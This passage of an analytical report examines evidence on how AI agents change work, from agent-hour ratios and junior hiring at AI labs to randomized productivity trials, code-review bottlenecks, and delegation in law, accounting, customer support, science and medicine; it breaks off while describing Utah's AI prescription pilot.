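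The 22% is a share of sessions, not of working hours, and an automatic classifier estimated it from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries. The figure also leaves out supervision that happens inside an ordinary session, such as reading a change before accepting it. The share of working time that employees spend supervising agents could therefore be much higher than 22%, or lower if meta-work sessions are short.

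The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. This is consistent with people deciding what to do and agents carrying it out, though larger companies tend to have more meetings anyway.

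### Fewer juniors among the new engineers

Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. In non-technical departments, juniors still account for about a quarter of new hires.

Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, but the number of juniors hired may not have fallen. The company tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring kept rising. If technical hiring also tripled, the company hired as many juniors as before. Managers do attribute part of the change to AI, though. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had reduced hiring because of it.

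Junior engineers usually start with well-defined tasks, which are also the easiest to give to an agent. Hochstein worries that a profession that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of seniors, because engineers develop senior-level judgment by doing this work first. Recruiting experienced people from elsewhere can solve the problem for one company but not for the whole industry. Anthropic's records can't show whether hiring of young workers has weakened across the economy.

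Interview notes also show that managers now comment more on autonomy and judgment, while technical domain expertise has become a smaller part of their assessments. Expertise predicted success in the Claude Code study, but the word has a different meaning there. People were rated higher if they gave precise directions and knew what to verify, and a hiring manager might well describe both as judgment. Knowing one technical specialty in depth may matter less if an agent can supply the details.

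### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar ratio for the company's research organization. In mid-August 2026, agents there ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. Until June, total agent time was below total human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

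eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 workdays come to 24.8 hours of running time, again added up across parallel agents. A few people contribute a lot to such totals. By June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 agent hours in a day.

Anthropic's ratio of 19 for its own research departments is about six times as high as OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers may delegate more, but the companies may also count running time differently, and OpenAI's data don't cover all of its agent use. Comparing the two ratios would require a shared definition of an agent hour.

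OpenAI also found that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so the true success rates could be lower than those in OpenAI's charts.

OpenAI studied what researchers delegate by sorting the text its agents wrote into stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code was the largest category in January. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical support, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text. This agrees with the Claude Code study, but the amount of text can understate how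 much planning agents do, because a decision that sets the direction for a month may take one sentence, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure more directly how much of its research and development AI does. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The August figure is far below the share of the company's code that Claude writes, as one would expect if people still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

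Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. Until they do, the rise from under 1% to 26% is hard to interpret, because a small change in how the models rate "leading" could reclassify many tasks at once.

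Another internal experiment tested Claude's planning at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If this continues, people may hand over more of the planning decisions that they still mostly make. However, choosing one next step is easier than directing a project for months, because someone has already chosen the question and done the work up to that point.

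Specialists disagree about how much coding agents increase research output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, put this figure into several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other people at METR disagree with it.

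### How far this applies to other workplaces

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents whose use they measure. The Next Web raised this conflict of interest in OpenAI's study of Codex, in which every statistic came from the company. OpenAI has since used the figure of 3.1 agent workdays in an essay about what businesses can gain from its products. Neither company has released the raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations. Still, some findings don't help the companies sell agents, such as agents waiting 80% of the time or needing help with most long tasks. These findings are easier to believe than the impressive ratios, which also depend more on how the companies count.

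The larger problem is that these employees are very unusual. They get new models early, know how they work, and have employers who want them to use agents as much as possible. Few other companies would let a typical employee use $600 of computing a day. According to OpenAI data in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Codex produced 99.8% of the text that AI generated for OpenAI's employees, compared with 63% at other organizations and 16.5% for individual users.

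Even the 63% figure overstates how common agents are at the other organizations, where only about 17% of active ChatGPT and Codex users used Codex. Agents write far more text per task than chats do, so a small group of users can account for most of the text.

Interviews suggest that some of the same changes are happening at ordinary businesses. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews the company conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. Layoffs were rare at these companies, but many had slowed their hiring, and AI tended to pay off most where a company had also changed people's roles. All 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't show how common these changes are. But the interviews do suggest that a business has to change who does what before it gets the most from agents, which takes longer than buying access to a model.

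## From more code to finished products

Writing code is only one stage of making software. People also have to decide what to build, review each change, make the parts work together and release the result. If agents speed up coding alone, the finished product arrives only somewhat sooner.

### How much a faster task speeds up a project

Amdahl's law, which explains why faster agents save little time when they mostly wait for people, also applies to whole projects:

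overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Dubach (2026), in a blog post on AI coding tools, estimates that writing code takes up 25–35% of the software development cycle, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for p.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code, and an agent makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 3 hours and everything else still takes 70, so the project takes 73 hours, a speedup of about 1.37 times. If the agent wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 70 hours, a speedup of about 1.43 times.

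Using AI for more of the work can help as much as making one part extremely fast. An agent that halved the time for 60% of the project would also cut the total to 70 hours. For some developers, coding takes up much less than 30% of the time. Dubach cites Software.com's monitoring of 250,000 developers, which found that the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. Making only that part ten times faster would speed up the work overall by a factor of 1.11.

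The formula holds the other 70 hours constant, but they may grow. If checking and repairing the agent's code takes an extra 10 hours, the speedup falls from 1.37 to 1.20, and an extra 27 hours would cancel it. The formula also describes a fixed project, but developers who can produce code with less effort may take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Researchers have to track work through to completion to find out how much more developers finish.

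### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on its Copilot tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; synchronous agents, which work while the developer supervises; and asynchronous agents, which work alone and submit a pull request.

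In this matched event study, the researchers paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. They measured how each developer's output changed from its average in the 11 weeks before adoption. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

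| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

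The last column adds up the separate effects. The total gain in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when synchronous agents are added, and 180% when asynchronous agents are added too. The gain in releases, which are numbered versions that people can install, is only about 30%. Asynchronous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish one themselves.

As with Anthropic's engineers, some developers may have adopted a tool just as they got busier. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted two non-AI products. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 109% rise with synchronous agents.

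The headline percentages give equal weight to occasional and full-time programmers. Among the least active quarter of developers, who averaged 0.4 commits a week, synchronous agents raised commits by 217%. Among the most active quarter, who averaged about 21 a week, synchronous agents raised commits by 62%, and asynchronous agents added only 7%. Since the most active developers produce most of the commits, total output grew less than the averages suggest.

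### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If output from the earlier stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by this factor:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter θ is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when its input rises by 1%. The parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily that input can replace human effort. A value near zero means the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions, while a value above one means plenty of code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers.

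The model fits the autocomplete results best when θ is about 0.75 and σ is about 0.25 (ρ = −3). Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, close to the 1.51 in the data. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of changed files by only 59%.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They fitted two parameters to five data points, gave every stage the same values, and assumed that people don't move their effort to the stages that need it most. Synchronous agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests were also much larger than the model predicts from the extra lines of code, probably because these agents help with the later stages too. In the speedup formula, newer tools raise p as well as s.

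A count of releases can miss increases in their size or quality, because a team that ships an update every second Friday will publish 26 a year however much each one contains. The sample is also smaller, because it includes only developers who had published releases before adopting a tool. Releases rose by 20% overall, but by 29% among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's synchronous agent.

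### More apps, but no more use

App store data show whether the additional software reaches the public. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New releases on Google Play had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000.

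The researchers added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months, counting ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. The total did not rise in any of the three stores. A larger share of new apps got almost no use. The share with fewer than ten ratings on Apple's store rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

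Either the additional apps are worse, or more apps are competing for the same limited attention. The data can't separate these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which can be valuable with 50 users and no public rating.

AI companies offer another comparison between code and a finished product, since their engineers' code is supposed to lead to better models. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. By Anthropic's count, each contributor merged on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024,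 so here too work on the end product sped up far less than the output of code.

The estimate of twice the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied most heavily on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted, so outsiders can't check much of its reasoning.

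### Randomized trials, from autocomplete to agents

In an event study, developers choose when to adopt a tool. A randomized trial avoids this self-selection by randomly assigning who may use AI, or for which tasks.

The best-known early result came from GitHub's own researchers, who had 95 developers build a simple web server. Those with Copilot's autocomplete finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that this result, from a single two-hour exercise, became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

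Larger trials at companies found smaller gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers and found that autocomplete increased completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained most. The trials tested a much weaker tool than today's agents.

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. They listed tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Developers lost time steering the AI, waiting for it and fixing its errors. This result applies to early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code unusually well, and is now mainly of historical interest.

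METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect (METR, 2026).

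### Developers who won't work without AI

METR considers the second trial's results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

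Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.75 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts the time from 80 hours to 42, a saving of 48%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, although most developers and tasks seem to have been unaffected. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some of them away. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

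The tasks that developers submitted show no sign of a large hidden speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But the reanalysis couldn't include the tasks that developers withheld, which may be the ones where AI saves the most time.

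Demirer and colleagues cite two other studies of agents that found productivity gains of 35–40%, well above the result of METR's second trial but well below their own figure for commits. The results differ partly because a count of commits includes the additional tasks a developer takes on, whether or not they were worth doing, while a trial that times a given task does not.

The effect of stronger models on output is also unclear. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, Demirer and colleagues found that the tool's effect on commits held steady under two successive models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) concludes the opposite. It notes that trials usually compare having AI with not having it, and that comparisons between agents often don't separate the effects of the model, the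 tool and its users. The rise after Opus 4.5 is similarly hard to attribute to the model alone, because Claude Code and its users' habits may have changed in the same weeks.

### Why developers feel faster than they are

In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower, a gap of about 40 percentage points. Misjudging the time spent is only one reason people overestimate what they gain from AI.

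AI also changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the time saved looks large, but the dashboard may matter little to the project.

Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using an agent for tasks that would have taken 40 hours by hand, and the other 36 hours on ordinary work. Doing all of it without AI would have taken 76 hours, so the person can honestly report being 1.9 times as fast. But suppose also that nobody would have done the agent tasks by hand, and that they are worth only as much as 6 hours of ordinary work. The week then produced 42 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a gain of 5%.

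In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers about gains in the speed and value of their work. METR (2026) reports a median speedup of 3 times, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

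The survey has the usual problems of self-reporting. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. That knowledge may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

Transcripts of coding sessions avoid some of these problems, but not the problem of changed tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that Claude Code sped up seven METR technical staff by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for in January 2026. The paper treats these figures as a loose upper limit on real productivity gains. Even a 13-fold speedup on 30% of someone's work would make their work overall only 1.38 times faster.

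Employers can make the same mistake by tracking how much AI their staff use instead of what work their staff finish. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon has dropped an internal leaderboard of token use and that Uber spent its AI budget in four months.

### When code outruns review

Agents have made code easier to produce, but someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to merge, even when it passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from their projects. The agents couldn't respond to comments, as they could in ordinary work, so many of the rejected solutions might have been accepted after a second attempt. But a reviewer would first have to explain what was wrong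 with each one.

Developers describe a similar burden. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, cited by Dubach, 66% said they were frustrated by AI answers that are "almost right but not quite." Such code can take longer to check than code that plainly fails, because the reviewer has to understand it to find the mistake.

Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for review and spends an hour on each pull request. It used to receive 15 a week, and with agents it now receives 40. If it still spends an hour on each, 20 pull requests join the queue every week, and that code is of no use until someone reviews it. If it cuts each review to half an hour, it can review all 40, but the reviewers miss more problems.

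Suppose one pull request in ten has a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80% of these in an hour but only 50% in half an hour. The number of faulty changes that get through each week rises from 0.3 before the team used agents (15 pull requests × 0.1 × 0.2) to 2 now (40 × 0.1 × 0.5). The team merges 2.7 times as many pull requests but lets through 6.7 times as many faults, even though the agents' code is no worse than its own.

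In the model Demirer and colleagues use, unreviewed AI output has no value. In practice, teams can still merge it, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* notes that researchers have begun counting agent-written pull requests merged with almost no review. Merging them raises output immediately, but any faults take up time later, often someone else's.

Surveys of whole organizations loosely fit this pattern. DORA, a research program at Google, asks software teams how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes cause failures. According to *Vibe Coding*, by DORA's 2024 report delivery speed and stability were both getting worse, even as developers expected AI to make them more productive. Dubach says DORA has also linked AI adoption to faster delivery but greater instability. These are correlations, and organizations that adopt AI quickly may also take more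 risks in other ways.

The evidence on code quality is mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study that Demirer and colleagues cite, found that the Cursor editor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. Complex code is harder to change safely, so it can slow down later work. At Anthropic, however, engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than their own. Reverting catches only the faults that someone noticed, but if agents' code had been much worse, engineers would probably have removed it more often.

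Maintenance also depends on whether people understand the code they have accepted. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested this with a website-building task. Participants first took a 12-question quiz on web programming, used to account for differences in skill. They then built a site, either having an agent write the code or writing most of it themselves. Afterward they answered questions about their code and had to extend it. Agents made participants more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of what they had built.

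Developers who don't understand their code well lose little time if an agent can also make the next change, but if the agent fails, they have to learn the code before they can fix it. Time studies usually end when the first version is finished, so they don't count this extra time.

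## Delegation in law, finance, science, medicine and customer support

Software engineers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, even if they don't fully understand it, but someone with the right training has to read a legal brief or a diagnosis to check it. The professions outside software also differ in how much of their material is on a computer, how much harm a mistake can do, and whether the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility for the result.

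### Law

Lawyers mostly use AI to do legal research, review long documents, and write first drafts of contracts, letters and briefs. They still advise clients, negotiate, appear in court and choose which arguments to make.

In some surveys, nearly all lawyers now use AI, but far fewer depend on it completely. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, put AI adoption at 94%. Only 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms told LexisNexis that they depended completely on AI to do their work, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026). Just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022 regularly use AI at work, according to Mach's *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026).

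Among US law firms with 20 or more lawyers, 28% said in November 2026 that they had fully implemented generative AI across multiple practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier (Blake, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, 2026). The share was higher, at 56%, among firms with at least 150 lawyers. But a firm can adopt AI widely without its lawyers using it much. In a survey by NALP, an association for legal careers, many US law graduates rarely used AI even though they had access to it (So, *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI*, 2026).

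The best controlled evidence on legal work comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), which randomly assigned 127 law students to do six realistic tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. o1-preview raised productivity, a measure combining quality and speed, by roughly 34% to 140% on the tasks where it had a clear effect. It also introduced some invented material. Students who used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, made about as many such errors as students without AI. Both tools are now old, and students may gain more from AI than experienced lawyers do.

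In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Courts in many countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry into it, so they are responsible for such mistakes no matter who or what wrote the draft.

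Even a low error rate requires a lot of checking. If a tool gets one citation in 50 wrong and a brief has 30 citations, the chance of at least one wrong citation is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). The lawyer therefore has to look up all 30, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. Checking them may still be much faster than doing the research by hand, but it won't reveal a better precedent that the tool missed.

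Lawyers seem well aware of the problem. In the LexisNexis survey, 81% said they felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, up from 70% a year earlier. LexisNexis sells such tools, so it has an interest in this result. A technology director at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland gave the company a commercial reason for caution: "No firm wants to be known for using AI badly."

### Accounting, finance and consulting

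Accountants use AI to enter and classify transactions and to reconcile a company's books with its bank statements. Financial analysts use it to build spreadsheet models and draft reports, and consultants use it to research markets and prepare presentations. People still sign audits, answer to clients and decide how to treat unusual transactions.

An accountant who delegates reconciliation to an AI has to review how it classified transactions as well as whether the totals match. The totals are easy to check, which makes reconciliation seem ideal for delegation, but they can match even when an entry is wrong. If the AI records a $5,000 machine as an ordinary expense when the company should spread its cost over several years, the books still balance, but the year's profit is too low.

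*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combines a survey of 277 accountants with records from an accounting software company. Firms that used generative AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers became 12% more detailed. Accountants who used AI reported supporting 55% more clients a week and spending about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry. The accountants weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so part of the 55% difference may exist because better-organized accountants were more likely to use it.

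*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks about developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better than those without it. The researchers designed another task, a business case, so that the spreadsheet seemed to support one answer while interview notes pointed to another. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, but the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

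Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so they may easily do a task that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023. The experiment still shows a risk of delegating analysis, since a report can be well written and persuasive but reach the wrong conclusion.

Webull reports that outside researchers who analyzed Claude conversations found consequential requests especially common when people wanted professional guidance on legal and financial matters. In nearly three quarters of all the conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Many of those asking about law or finance were probably clients or members of the public, so their requests may replace a visit to an accountant rather than show what accountants delegate.

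### Customer support

Companies use AI to answer customers' routine questions about orders, payments, refunds and passwords, and leave disputes, suspected fraud and unusual problems to employees. A company can also use an API to have AI handle the whole exchange without an employee.

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), tested a more limited use. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support employees at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which employees could use, edit or ignore. Employees with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced employees gained the most, while the best employees gained little speed and the quality of their work declined slightly. The researchers think the model learned the best employees' methods from their chats, and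 that its suggestions spread those methods to the others.

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The same year, Commonwealth Bank in Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 support jobs, which it had made after introducing a voice bot, and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it still needed.

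The share of contacts that AI resolves alone can overstate how well a support system works. Of 100 customers who contact a company, 60 might end the chat without asking for a person. If 12 of those 60 gave up and called the next day, AI resolved at most 48 of the 100 problems. A company that counts each chat separately would still report 60%, and would count the 12 calls as new contacts. The true figure may be lower than 48%, because customers who give up and switch to a competitor don't call back.

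### Science: more ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists use AI more than most other professionals do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. It also analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and listed more than 2,600 specialized AI models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

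Scientists use general language models mainly for analysis, coding and preparing papers, and specialized models for predictions and data in their own field. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated the seven hours saved themselves, and software developers have badly misjudged their own time savings.

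About 44% said that their main research bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection, over the past two years. Using a model to generate more hypotheses does not increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about a quarter.

Checking AI output also uses up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. How hard it is to check a result depends on the field. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists who want to confirm a predicted protein function have to make the protein and test it. Codreanu, interviewed by Gamble (2026) for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, expected that scientists would still have to validate results even if models became very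 good, at least in the short and medium term.

Usage logs show a similar division of work. Anthropic compared research sessions from August and September 2026 with its estimates of how researchers spend their time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives these figures:

| Research task | Share of researchers' time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
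|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

In a separate survey, 528 scientists ranked developing ideas as the most important activity for their results, followed by gathering data. These are the two activities for which the scientists in the logs used AI least, relative to the time they spend on them. Gathering data often requires physical work, and Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves or doubt that current models are good at it. Scientists may also develop ideas in sessions that the classifier counts as data analysis.

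OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of scientists in its study used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. That is a share of people, while Anthropic's 4.2% is a share of sessions, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. For example, a scientist who asks for ideas once a month and for help with code every day fits both.

The full report by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) covers more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. When exploring a new direction, scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, but once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked for criticism or improvements. They asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests for research tasks, and more often when the task required greater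 expertise. Scientists can also check an answer without sending another message, so they may have carefully reviewed many of the other answers too.

### A randomized trial with social scientists

Few studies have randomly assigned professionals to use current agents in their own work over several months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes one that began in March 2026. The researchers recruited social scientists who hadn't adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, and compared them with a control group over six months.

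Those with access were more likely than the control group to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%), which test whether a result holds up under different assumptions. They also started 14% more empirical projects but didn't post or submit more papers.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), an earlier survey of 1,260 researchers, reported a more impressive result, but without random assignment. Regular users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Productive researchers may adopt agents sooner, which would explain at least part of the difference.

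The trial doesn't rule out that agents increase the number of papers. Social scientists often need more than six months to turn a new project into a paper, and the free access lasted only two. People in the control group could also get an agent on their own, and regular use among the social scientists surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October. The two groups therefore differed only modestly in how much they used AI, which makes any effect harder to detect.

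More projects also mean more code to review. In a World Bank blog post, *AI is writing more research code*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) report that agents scored 77% to 81% on the test their team uses to hire research assistants. But the agents' code was complex, and their reasons for analytical decisions were unclear. An economist might have to reconstruct why an agent dropped certain households from a sample before trusting the result.

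AI can help with the checking too. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles, using the data and code published with them. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles (78%), counting those in appendices. Someone still has to decide which discrepancies matter, since some may be minor and the 78% figure doesn't mean that most of the articles reached wrong conclusions.

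### Medicine: notes and images

Two thirds of US physicians used some form of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% the year before, according to surveys by the American Medical Association. One common use is documentation. An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor edits and signs.

AI scribes may save doctors less time than expected. Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health to use one of two scribes or to write notes as usual. Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by about 9.5% relative to the control group, while Microsoft's scribe had no clear effect. Doctors still had to read each draft. The tools have probably improved since then.

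AI has produced stronger results in reading medical images. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues first reported in 2023, a specialized AI system gave each scan a risk score. The highest-risk scans went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group with standard double reading, and they found 244 cancers compared with 203. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the hospitals had delegated much of the second reading but not the diagnosis.

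### How delegation widens in Utah's acne pilot

Utah has allowed AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it can waive certain rules for a company during the test of a new service. Doctronic began using AI for renewals there in January 2026. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Patients choose a drug they already take and answer medical questions, and the AI either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

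In October, Nolla Health began offering new prescriptions for acne through a similar pilot, at prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). This is a larger step, because no doctor has previously chosen the drug for the patient. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

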